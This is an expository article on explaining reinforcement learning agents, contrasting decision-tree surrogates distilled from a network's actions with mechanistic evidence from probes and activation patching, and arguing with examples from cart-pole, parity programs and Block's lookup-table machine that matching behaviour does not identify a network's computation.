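# Behavioral surrogates and mechanistic explanations of reinforcement learning agents

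## Background: policies, surrogates and looking inside a network

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act and rewarding it according to the results. An agent might steer a robot arm, play a video game or land a simulated spacecraft. In most current work, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and training determines its numerical settings, called weights. Such networks can be very good at their tasks, but a person can learn almost nothing from reading their weights.

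Researchers have studied these networks from outside and from inside. From outside, they fit a behavioral surrogate, a small decision tree or short program that picks the same actions as the network. From inside, they record and alter the numbers the network computes on its way to an action. A mechanistic explanation describes which parts of the network carry which information and how they cause its actions. A surrogate is much easier to read than the network, and readers may well take it for an explanation of the network. Whether it is one depends on what the surrogate matches and how researchers checked the match.

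### The agent and its policy

The standard teaching example is a cart on a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top. The rules given here are from *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a library of practice environments. At each time step the agent receives the state, which is four numbers giving the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent then takes one of two actions, pushing the cart left or right, always with the same force. Every step earns a reward of +1. The episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from vertical, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center, or 500 steps have passed (200 in an older version).

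A policy is the rule by which the agent turns a state into an action. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, give the usual formal picture: a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

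$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A programmer chooses the shape of the network and a training algorithm but doesn't write the policy. The untrained network pushes the cart more or less at random, and the algorithm shifts the weights toward choices that led to more reward. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, trained a network on a version of the task in which the force can vary continuously. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units each, or roughly 67,000 weights, for a problem with four inputs and one output. The resulting policy works, but anyone who wants to know what rule it follows has to find out by experiment.

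### Distilling the network into a tree

A very small model may be enough to reproduce the performance of such a network. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a network with a single hidden layer to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right. It earned the maximum reward of 200, averaged over 100 runs. They fitted decision trees of various sizes to its behavior, and a tree with only three nodes also earned the maximum. A three-node tree asks one question about the state and has two possible answers. For instance, it could push left if the pole's angular velocity is below some threshold and push right otherwise.

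Distillation trains a surrogate on a network's actions or on the values the network assigns to actions. The simplest method is to run the network for many episodes, record each state and the action taken, and fit a tree to these pairs with a standard algorithm. The algorithm finds the variable and threshold that best separate left pushes from right pushes, splits the data there, and repeats the search within each part until the tree reaches a size limit. This is behavior cloning, and its well-known defect is that the tree learns only from states the network visits. A good network keeps the pole nearly upright, so the record contains hardly any states in which the pole leans badly. Once the tree makes a small error, the pole leans further than it did in the recorded states. The tree has no data for that situation, so its next push is likely to be worse.

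*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that an imitator that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states its teacher visits can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ errors over $T$ steps once it is in control. With one error per thousand states and an episode of 200 steps, that is up to 40 errors, whereas multiplying the error rate by the number of steps gives only 0.2. The paper's remedy is a loop called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which runs as follows for the pole.

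1. Run the network and record each state with the network's action.
2. Fit a tree to the record.
3. Let the tree control the cart, and note the states it reaches, including those in which the pole is close to falling.
4. Feed each of these states to the network and add the network's action to the record.
5. Fit a new tree to the whole record and return to step 3. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that does best on validation.

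The loop reduces the worst-case loss of reward from a multiple of $T^2$ to a multiple of $uT$, where $u$ is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. In some tasks $u$ is small, but in cart-pole it can be as large as all the reward left in the episode, because one badly timed push drops the pole. Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, therefore gives such critical states more weight when fitting the tree. Each state's weight is the reward the network can expect there minus the reward it can expect after the worst available action. In the video game Pong, VIPER reached a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while plain DAgger needed 7,967.

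The saving makes the tree less informative about the network. A tree fitted in this way can depart from the network's choice wherever that choice has little effect on the score, so it is partly an imitation of the network and partly a solution to the task.

Distillation works much better on some tasks than on others. Kohler and colleagues produced roughly 40,000 distilled policies using several variants of the procedure. On simple control problems such as cart-pole, the surrogates almost always matched the network's reward. On simulated robots and Atari games, their average reward was lower than the network's, even with the best variant. Behavior cloning did worse than DAgger on the control problems and the robots.

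### Agreement, and on which states

The obvious measure of a surrogate is the share of states in which it picks the same action as the network. Much of the literature calls this fidelity; *ReShap* (2026), for example, defines it as action agreement with the trained policy. Writing $\pi$ for the network, $\hat\pi$ for the surrogate and $d$ for a distribution of states,

$$\text{agreement}_d(\hat\pi, \pi) = \Pr_{s \sim d}\,[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)].$$

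In practice, researchers estimate it on states not used for fitting. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees fitted to 100,000 recorded pairs and scored on a separate 20,000.

The subscript $d$ should not be dropped, because agreement between a tree and a network depends on the states used to measure it. The figure can differ between the states the network visits, the states the tree visits, and states drawn evenly from every possible angle and speed. In the states the network visits, the pole is almost always near vertical. A report of 98 percent agreement is incomplete unless it names the states, and even then it does not measure agreement in other states.

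Agreement also counts every disagreement equally, which makes it a poor guide to performance. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a corridor in which the agent starts in the middle. To collect the largest reward, $T$, the agent must walk left and then turn down just before the end. The right-hand end gives a reward almost as large. A policy that always goes left matches the best policy at every step except the turn, yet it receives no reward. Always going right earns almost the maximum, even though it contradicts the best policy at nearly every step.

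*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports similar results in real games. A surrogate for MsPacman agreed with its network in 82.9 percent of cases but played badly, while a tree for RoadRunner agreed in only 54.7 percent and played better than its network.

Conversely, two policies can score equally and still act differently. The tree that Al-Tamari and Kadour distilled from their pole-balancing network kept the pole up in all 50 test episodes, as the network did. However, the network applied smoothly varying force, while the tree switched rapidly between hard pushes in opposite directions. This was a master's seminar project, and its numbers need caution because it describes the pole swinging to about 0.5 radians either way, although its own rules end an episode at 0.2095 radians. The qualitative result is still expected, because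 a tree of this type can produce only as many levels of force as it has endpoints.

### Looking inside: activations, probes and interventions

The methods above use only the network's inputs and outputs. The other approach examines what the network computes between them. When a state enters the network, each unit computes a number, called its activation, from its weights and the numbers in the previous layer. Activations are straightforward to record. For example, *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), which deals with a robot-control policy, describes feeding stored observations through the network and saving the output of every layer.

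The saved activations aren't labeled with what they represent, so researchers train probes. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum of activations, fitted to examples with known answers. In the pole example, a researcher might label each state by whether the pole will fall within the next ten steps, then fit a probe to predict that label from the hidden units. If the probe predicts well on new states, the activations contain information about an approaching fall.

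A network's activations may contain a property that the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a probe may be detecting something merely correlated with the property, and that later layers may never use what the probe has found. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) also distinguishes between a property being present in an activation and the network using it. In cart-pole, for example, the network receives the angle and angular velocity as inputs, so the first hidden layer is likely to retain some trace of nearly anything that depends on them, whether or not the trained network uses it.

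To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, one has to change them while the network runs and watch the action. The crudest intervention sets some activations to zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends copying activations from another run rather than zeroing them, because the experimenter can then choose which piece of information to change. Its examples come from language models. One runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting a chosen group of activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, the overwritten activations carried information about which landmark the sentence names.

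The same experiment works for the pole. We run the network on a state where the pole leans left and save its activations. Then we run it on a state that differs only in that the pole leans right, with one hidden unit overwritten with its saved value. If the push changes sides, that unit carries information about the lean and the action depends on it. Copying the entire hidden layer of a network with only one would show nothing, since everything reaches the output through that layer and the second run would repeat the first run's action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies patching to robot policies that take written instructions and camera images, and notes that each layer and position of interest needs a separate run.

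The direction of copying also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda start from a clean run, in which the behavior occurs, and a corrupted run, in which it does not. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behavior. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the original activations are necessary for it. If the behavior requires two units at once, restoring either one alone does not bring it back, but corrupting either one breaks it. An experimenter who only tried restoring each unit alone would therefore wrongly dismiss both. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching results hold only for the distribution of inputs tested, so the choice of inputs is as much a part of the evidence here as it is when measuring a surrogate's agreement with a policy.

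### Three claims about one agent

Suppose a one-question tree agrees with the pole-balancing network in 99 percent of the states the network visits. A natural conclusion is that the agent will push right when the pole is falling to the right. This is a claim about what the agent will do, and more episodes of the same kind can confirm or refute it. A second claim is that the network decides by comparing the angular velocity with a threshold. This is about how the network computes its action, and the tree alone cannot establish it, because the network might combine all four inputs smoothly and still almost always choose the same action as the tree. A third claim is that the agent is trying to keep the pole upright. This is about what the agent is pursuing, whatever "pursuing" means for a network. The cart-pole reward requires both an upright pole and a cart within bounds, so good balancing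 does not show which of these, if either, the agent is pursuing.

People who build surrogates differ in how many of these claims they make. Bastani and colleagues need almost none of them. They want a controller that a computer can prove safe, so they replace the network with the tree. Using a simplified model of the physics, an automatic solver proved in 1.5 seconds that their cart-pole tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps. The proof is about the tree, so it would hold even if the tree worked nothing like the network.

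Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, try to understand the agent, but only from its observable behavior. They call black-box behaviorist analysis "inherently limited", citing Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, but defend it as useful for checking performance and building trust, especially where nobody has access to the mechanism or a theory of it. Their tree predicts the agent's action, its future reward and the next change in the state. They assume that every state variable has a plain meaning, such as a physical quantity. A tree with 450 endpoints, built without looking inside the network, showed that an agent trained to land a simulated spacecraft had a lopsided policy. Its approaches from the right swung wider and sometimes missed the landing zone, after which the craft had to shuffle along the ground into place.

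In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) distill a policy into a tree, take the path of rules that leads to a particular action, and use a language model to turn that path into an English explanation. They write that the path gives rules the agent "may have reasoned with", and stress the "may" because the tree only approximates the agent's real process. Yet they tell the language model outright that the agent chooses to look at a subset of features. When a user asked why a simulated medic had passed over a victim, the model's answer included one possible reason, that the medic had not considered the victim, and cited the victim's absence from the tree's path. In the main user study, 32 participants judged which explanations were most helpful, not whether they were true of the network.

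In the successor paper, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim. They hold that the rules approximate the agent's rationale and can help to infer "possible intent", though they concede that a decision tree does not explicitly model causality. In their example, a simulated rescue engineer's path contains only questions about unexplored rooms and none about rubble, so they infer that the engineer is currently interested in exploring. They checked such explanations against known intentions by using agents that follow hand-written strategies. Success in this test shows that a tree can recover the purpose of an agent designed around an explicit strategy, but a trained network has no hand-written strategy to check the explanation against.

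## Why the same actions can come from different computations

A trained network computes each action in a definite way, even though nobody wrote down a strategy for it. A surrogate that picks the same actions may share most of that computation or none of it. The surrogate can match the network to one of four degrees, each of which includes the one before it.

1. Same actions on visited states. Surrogate and network choose the same action in every state of some recorded set, such as the states the network reaches in ordinary episodes.
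2. Same actions on all inputs. They choose the same action in every state that either could receive, including states that never come up in practice. Such a pair is input-output equivalent.
3. Same algorithm. They also reach each action through the same intermediate results, in the same order.
4. Same causal organization. Each part of one also has a counterpart in the other, and changing a part has the same effect as changing its counterpart.

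To put the last requirement in symbols, let $\pi_i(s)$ be the network's action in state $s$ after an intervention $i$, such as fixing the activation of one unit. Every such $i$ needs a counterpart $m(i)$ in the surrogate with

$$\hat\pi_{m(i)}(s) = \pi_i(s) \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

and every intervention on the surrogate needs a counterpart in the network.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, include a similar requirement in their definition of implementing a computation. The physical system's states must correspond to the computation's states across all the relevant inputs and perturbations. Matching one recorded run is not enough, because anyone can construct such a correspondence from the record afterwards. They also note that a lookup table and a recurrent network (one whose units feed back into each other) count as equivalent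 if we compare only their inputs and outputs.

### Two programs for parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Two different programs can compute it for four bits. The running-bit program starts with a stored bit $r = 0$, reads the inputs one at a time, flips $r$ whenever the input is 1, and outputs $r$ at the end. The table program stores the four inputs in four memory cells and looks up the answer in a table with sixteen rows, one for each possible string. The two programs give the same answer for all sixteen strings.

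A program that outputs 1 whenever any input is 1 does not compute parity, but it gives the right answer for the five four-bit strings with at most one 1. If a researcher's record contained only those five strings, the program would agree with the parity programs every time, even though it agrees with them on only nine of all sixteen strings.

The running-bit program and the table program give the same output for every input, so an experimenter has to intervene on their stored values to tell them apart. The experimenter pauses each program after two inputs and copies in stored values from the same program's run on a second string, the donor, paused at the same point. Copying $r$ always makes the running-bit program finish as though its first two inputs had the donor's parity. In the table program, copying one cell works only half the time. For example, if the original string begins 00 and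 the donor begins 11, both beginnings have parity 0, but copying the first cell produces 10, which has parity 1. The experimenter has to copy both cells to get the right result for every pair of strings.

One could treat the two cells together as the counterpart of $r$, but other parts of the table program would still have no counterpart in the running-bit program. Changing a single row of the table changes the answer for exactly one string. The running-bit program's update rule has four cases (stored bit 0 or 1, input 0 or 1), and changing any one of them alters at least seven of the sixteen answers.

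The same example shows that two programs can share an algorithm without sharing a causal organization. Suppose the table program also keeps a running parity bit in a log that it never reads. On every run, the log goes through the same values as $r$. A probe would read the parity off the log perfectly, and a researcher who compared only intermediate results would find the whole running-bit algorithm in the table program. But flipping the logged bit after the second input doesn't change the answer, whereas flipping $r$ reverses it.

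### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's two kinds of equivalence

In cognitive science, David Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels of explanation for information-processing systems. The computational level describes what function the system computes and why that function suits the task. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns inputs into outputs. The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The two parity programs are alike at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level.

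A surrogate that matched a network on all inputs would give the function the network computes, but not why that function suits the task. Marr's computational level includes both. Causal organization does not fit neatly into one of Marr's levels, because it requires real parts that play the roles in the algorithm, but a silicon chip and a set of gears could share it.

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. He wanted evidence of strong equivalence between programs and people, much of which had to come from measurements such as reaction times. If people are slow on exactly the problems that take a program many steps, that is some reason to think they use the program's method.

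This kind of evidence is not available for the pole-balancing network. A feed-forward network, in which numbers pass through the layers only once, performs the same number of operations for every state, whereas a tree may need one test for some states and five for others. So a surrogate that matches the network's actions perfectly is weakly equivalent to it, but timing can't help show that the two perform the same computation.

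### Why a match does not identify the computation

The argument against reading a surrogate as the network's own method has three premises.

Premise 1: Many different computations produce the same function from states to actions.

Premise 2: The fitting procedure selects a surrogate for how well it reproduces the network's outputs, and for nothing inside the network.

The third premise is that evidence equally likely under several hypotheses about the network's computation gives no reason to prefer one of them to the others.

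Conclusion: A match between surrogate and network cannot by itself show which computation the network performs.

Premise 3 is a consequence of Bayes' rule. For two hypotheses $A$ and $B$ about the computation and some evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If $A$ and $B$ lead to the same actions, a record of actions is equally likely under both. The middle ratio is then 1, so the record does not change the odds.

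Premise 2 is true of the distillation methods described earlier. Even VIPER's reward estimates do not concern the hidden layers. Premise 2 would be false if the fitting procedure also compared the surrogate's intermediate results with the network's activations, but the standard methods do not do this.

The conclusion includes the words "by itself" because a match does rule out some programs. For example, sixteen correct parity answers eliminate the program that checks for any 1. A researcher may also have independent reasons to expect networks of a certain type to compute in a certain way, and those reasons enter through the prior odds. If $A$ is a hundred times as probable as $B$ before the match, it is still a hundred times as probable afterward. The researcher should then present the independent reasons as the evidence for $A$ over $B$, since the match did not change the odds between them.

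The remaining premise, Premise 1, is trivially true of computer programs, because a programmer can always add useless steps. The premise would be of little interest if networks with the same behavior differed only in that way. Sun and Toneva (2026) studied more substantial differences in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They devised six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare the result with the correct sequence, and two use counting to detect duplicates. Sun and Toneva coded each procedure by hand as a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and generated 100 variants of each transformer, changing the architecture and weights but keeping the procedure.

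All 600 models scored above 96 percent, so accuracy was little help in identifying which procedure a model used. Activations were much more useful. Sun and Toneva measured how well a linear transformation turns one model's activations into another's, and used this to compute a score that is high when two sets of models are indistinguishable on that measure. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

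Hand-coded networks show only that such differences are possible. Sun and Toneva compared trained networks from two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found different internal circuits for this task in the two families. The similarity score averaged 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them, though two Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models. Such a score can show that two networks work differently without showing how either works.

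### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a conversational machine that works like the parity table. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is only a capacity to behave in certain ways. His example uses the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

People can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines programmers who record every string that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge replies, it repeats this with the strings that begin with all three sentences,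 and so on. In a variant, the programmers store the conversations as a tree with a branch for each remark the judge might make and one prepared reply to each.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

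Distillation has the same structure as the tree variant. The network supplies the actions, much as the programmers supply the replies, and the fitting procedure stores them in a tree. When the tree balances the pole well, it does so by copying good actions that the network learned in training. Its success is not evidence that the network computes those actions using anything like the tree's tests.

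Philosophers still disagree about Block's verdict. The reply *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This dispute over what the word "intelligence" should cover doesn't affect the argument about surrogates, which requires only the weaker claim that a table and a thinking person could produce the same replies by different processes.

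Block also warns against concluding too much from a difference in processing. He imagines Martians who behave as humans do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he says that denying them intelligence for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". The same caution applies to surrogates, since an engineer who wants to know only whether the pole will stay up in ordinary conditions does not need a surrogate that shares the network's algorithm.

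### Are small surrogates better evidence?

An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block considers this objection himself, using an old estimate that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical 20-word English sentences. If $10^{15}$ of these make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the machine needs $10^{1500}$ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

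Block answers that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which a merely possible counterexample can refute. This answer works for him but would be a poor defense of Premise 1. Claims about a network's computation are empirical, and we can ignore a rival hypothesis that requires more memory than the universe can hold. The objection then continues that a distilled tree is nothing like a giant table, and that a three-node tree that matches a network in ten thousand states must have captured something real, because it is too small to memorize ten thousand answers.

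It has indeed captured something, and learning theory gives a way to measure how much. Suppose the researcher chooses a surrogate from a finite collection $H$ fixed in advance, and the surrogate agrees with the network on all of $m$ independently drawn states. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of states from the same distribution on which they disagree is at most

$$\frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

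There are 8,000 trees that compare one of the four cart-pole variables with one of 1,000 possible thresholds and push left on one side of it and right on the other. With 10,000 states and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound for these trees is about 0.12 percent. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ tables with a separate entry for each of the 10,000 states, and the bound for them is about 69 percent, which is useless. Successive states in an episode are not independent, so a real study would need more data than this calculation suggests. Still, a small surrogate that fits is much better evidence about unseen states than a large one that fits.

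The bound covers unseen states from the same distribution, but it doesn't cover all inputs or constrain intermediate results. Inferring the network's algorithm from a compact surrogate requires the further assumption that the network is compact in the same way. Block makes a related point about artificial intelligence researchers who would repair the behavioral definition by requiring that an intelligent system avoid an exponential explosion of search. He replies that they have conceded his point, because their new condition is about internal processing.

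Block also sketches a machine that needs no giant table. It predicts a person's replies by computing the paths of all the particles in that person's body. Simulating a year of conversation requires the same equations as simulating an hour, so the amount of computation need not grow exponentially with length. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, which is debatable, and he concedes that it may be physically impossible. But it shows that even if we rule out tables that grow exponentially, more than one computation could still produce the same replies.

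Compactness also depends on the form of the description. A tree that tests one bit at a time has to test every bit on every path to compute parity, because changing any bit changes the answer. It needs 16 endpoints for four bits and 1,048,576 for twenty, while the running-bit program stays the same length. If a network computed parity with a running bit, a researcher who looked only for small trees would find none and might conclude that the network had no simple method. Looking for short programs doesn't identify a single method either, since another short program counts the ones and outputs the remainder after division by two.

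*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that a network with $M$ neurons can represent a decision tree with $2^M$ leaves, where each test may combine several inputs. For example, ten neurons are enough to represent a tree with 1,024 leaves.

### Rewriting a network exactly as a tree

A stronger reason to think trees might be the right form for explaining networks is that a large class of networks are exactly equivalent to trees. Most of these networks use the ReLU unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on (positive) and which are off (zero), only addition and multiplication by constants remain, so the network reduces to one linear formula.

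Consider a made-up controller for the pole with two ReLU units. Let $a$ be the angle and $v$ the angular velocity, in suitable units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a+v), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, -a), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 - h_2.$$

The controller pushes right if the score is positive and left otherwise. The equivalent tree first tests whether $a+v$ is positive and then whether $a$ is negative. Each of its four endpoints holds a formula for the score.

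| | $a < 0$ | $a \ge 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a+v > 0$ | $2a+v$ | $a+v$ |
| $a+v \le 0$ | $a$ | $0$ |

The tree gives the same score as the network for every angle and velocity. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feed-forward ReLU network has an equivalent tree of this general type. For reinforcement learning, *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a procedure for building the tree directly from the weights and biases of a network with one output unit.

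*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends the construction to other kinds of network, including recurrent and image networks. The result is exact when the hidden units are piecewise linear, meaning their output consists of straight segments. Smooth units require an approximation.

In their construction, the tree has one level for each neuron, and with ReLU units each level can double the number of nodes. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 256 units, the size of the pole-balancing network described earlier, has $2^{512}$ conceivable on-off patterns, or about $10^{154}$. Most of these can never occur, because with only four inputs the first layer can divide the space of states into at most about 178 million regions. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which studies such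 regions in trained policies, cites work showing that the number of regions is typically proportional to the number of neurons, far below the theoretical maximum. Even so, the tests in these trees combine many inputs at once, and Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand. They use the trees to calculate how much each input contributes to the output.

The exact tree is built from the network's weights, so each of its tests corresponds to a particular neuron being on or off. A distilled tree is fitted to the network's actions, and its tests need not correspond to anything inside the network.

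Even the exact tree does not preserve the network's causal organization. In the example, forcing $h_1$ to zero is a single change in the network, but getting the same effect in the tree requires rewriting both formulas in the top row of the table. In a large network, switching off one unit in an early layer could mean rewriting formulas and tests throughout millions of branches of the tree. So a tree can come directly from a network's weights and match it on every input, yet still misrepresent which parts one could change separately.

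### What behavioral trials can establish

The examples so far show that behavior does not always determine the computation. The preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a theorem about experiments. It considers a claim about a mechanism $\theta$, such as that a measured property of its internal structure exceeds a given value. An experimenter chooses from a finite set of actions, each of which sets up the system in some way, lets it run and records certain variables. A certificate is a rule for when to stop and assert the claim, with probability at most $\alpha$ of asserting it when it is false.

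Whether a certificate can ever succeed depends on a quantity they call the information distance:

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_w \; \inf_{\theta'} \; \sum_a w_a \, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\right).$$

Here $\theta'$ ranges over the rival mechanisms, which are those for which the claim is false, and $P^a_\theta$ is the distribution of the recorded outcome when the experimenter takes action $a$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount of evidence that one trial gives for the true mechanism over a rival. The weight $w_a$ is the share of trials that use action $a$. $D^*$ is therefore the average evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials among the actions as well as possible.

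If $D^*$ is positive, any certificate that is sure to succeed needs on average at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials, which is about 300 when $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.01$. If $D^*$ is zero, some mechanism for which the claim is false produces the same data as the true mechanism, or arbitrarily similar data. Any decision rule then asserts the claim with the same or nearly the same probability under both mechanisms, so a rule that rarely asserts the claim when it is false must also rarely assert it when it is true. He and colleagues prove that the probability of asserting the claim when it is true stays at or below $\alpha$ at every sample size, so running more trials does not help.

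Two constructed systems produce the same behavior through different computations. The first is a recurrent network of four binary units. At each update, every unit correctly computes the parity of the other three with a probability between 0.78 and 0.85. The second is a feed-forward chain in which each unit copies the one before it and is right about 70 percent of the time. The experimenter sets the first unit and reads an output two updates later.

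In the recurrent network, unit 1's current value depends on the values of units 2, 3 and 4 one step earlier, which depended on the starting values. The combined inputs to those three units include unit 1's starting value three times and every other unit's twice. Pairs cancel in a parity calculation, so only one copy of unit 1's starting value remains, and the network behaves like a noisy wire from unit 1 to itself. The chain is also a noisy wire, and He and colleagues set its reliability so that in both systems the output equals the input with a probability of 57.8 percent, regardless of the other units' starting values.

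Cutting the recurrent network into parts always disrupts how its units constrain each other. In the chain, the first unit has no incoming connections, so a cut on its incoming side disrupts nothing. $D^*$ is zero for the claim that the system is integrated in this sense when experiments are limited to that input and that output.

This match holds only at a delay of two updates. The two systems behave differently at one or three updates, so an experimenter could tell them apart by varying the delay. But He and colleagues also prove that every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward twin for any delay chosen in advance. The twin has a separate copy of the units for each time step, and each copy feeds the next. A network of $n$ units followed for $T$ updates needs a twin with $n(T+1)$ units. Block's machine has a similar limitation, since its programmers must know how long the test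 will last.

The twin's size also matters for the compactness objection. For a network of 30 binary units followed for ten updates, the rival hypothesis is the twin, a feed-forward network of ordinary size with 330 units. A table of the original network's possible starting states would have over a billion rows.

Recording from inside the system quickly distinguishes the original pair. Reading one interior unit, with a sensor that errs 10 percent of the time, gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the true system after about 17 trials. Reading all four units gives the same odds after about four. But recording is not always enough. In a five-unit parity network with two unrecorded units, the recorded data depend only on the product of those two units' fidelities (how accurately each one computes), so no recording of the other three, however long, can reveal the two values separately. Directly setting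 the value of one unrecorded unit once per trial removes the ambiguity.

A good predictive fit is not enough to identify the computation either, even when the model has the right form. He and colleagues fitted surrogate networks to as many as 262,144 transitions observed under intervention. With that much data, the surrogates' predictions were almost perfect, yet 1 percent of the surrogates still misstated the degree of integration by more than 20 percent. The measure of integration jumps at certain boundaries, so two nearly identical networks can have quite different values if they lie on opposite sides of a boundary.

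The theorem explains why more episodes of the pole-balancing agent cannot confirm that its network compares angular velocity with a threshold. As long as the network might produce the same actions without making that comparison, behavioral trials have an information distance of zero. A researcher who had good grounds to exclude all but two mechanisms, and knew a state in which those two act differently, could identify the right one from behavior alone.

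Behavior can also support claims about what information an agent must carry. For example, one theorem derives a world model from competence at a wide range of goals. Such claims are weaker than claims about the agent's algorithm.

If networks trained on the same task always learned the same computation, the rivals would not arise in practice. He and colleagues tested whether they do with 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, trained to report the running parity of six-bit sequences. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. The researchers then copied activations from a donor run after three of the six bits, as in the four-bit example. For every possible set of hidden units, they computed how often copying that set made the network continue with the donor's parity.

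In ten of the networks, the smallest set that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time contained two units. In nineteen it contained three, and in one it contained four. The number could also change during training while accuracy stayed at or very near 100 percent. Language models also varied in this way. On a sentence-completion task, the original GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, the components that move information between words. Five models of the same architecture, which differed from each other only in their random starting point, needed two.

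These numbers show that the networks differ in causal organization, but they may still use the same algorithm. For example, two networks could both keep a running parity, one in two units and the other across three. The networks also learned from labeled examples rather than reward, so the result applies to reinforcement learning agents only by analogy. Still, all 30 networks had the same training method, architecture and final behavior, and these did not determine which parts of each network performed the computation.

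Enough interventions can settle such claims. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set of attention heads was sufficient for a task, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The common practice of estimating a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and judging the claim by that estimate was much less reliable. In tests on the GPT-2 models with claims that were false by half a percentage point, this method led to accepting the false claim 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000. Explanations built from a network's internals also may not be unique, since more than one algorithm may fit the same circuit.

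## Variables in a surrogate and features in the network

A decision tree can test only the variables its builder supplies. Suppose a network has learned from screen images to play a game in which a paddle slides along the bottom of the screen and hits a ball. A tree that tested individual pixels would be unreadable, so the researcher writes a program to extract the coordinates of the ball and paddle from each image, then fits the tree to those coordinates. The tree's first test is "ball is left of paddle", and the tree chooses the same action as the network in nearly every recorded state.

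The network received a grid of color values rather than those coordinates, and it may or may not have learned to compute where the ball is relative to the paddle. It could instead estimate where the ball will land, or respond separately to bright patches in dozens of regions of the screen, with each response pushing the paddle a little to one side. In either case the tree might fit just as well, although no part of the network would hold the answer to the tree's first question. "Ball is left of paddle" is a variable in the surrogate. It is also a feature of the network only if the network encodes it in its activations and uses it to choose actions, and fitting the tree tests neither condition.

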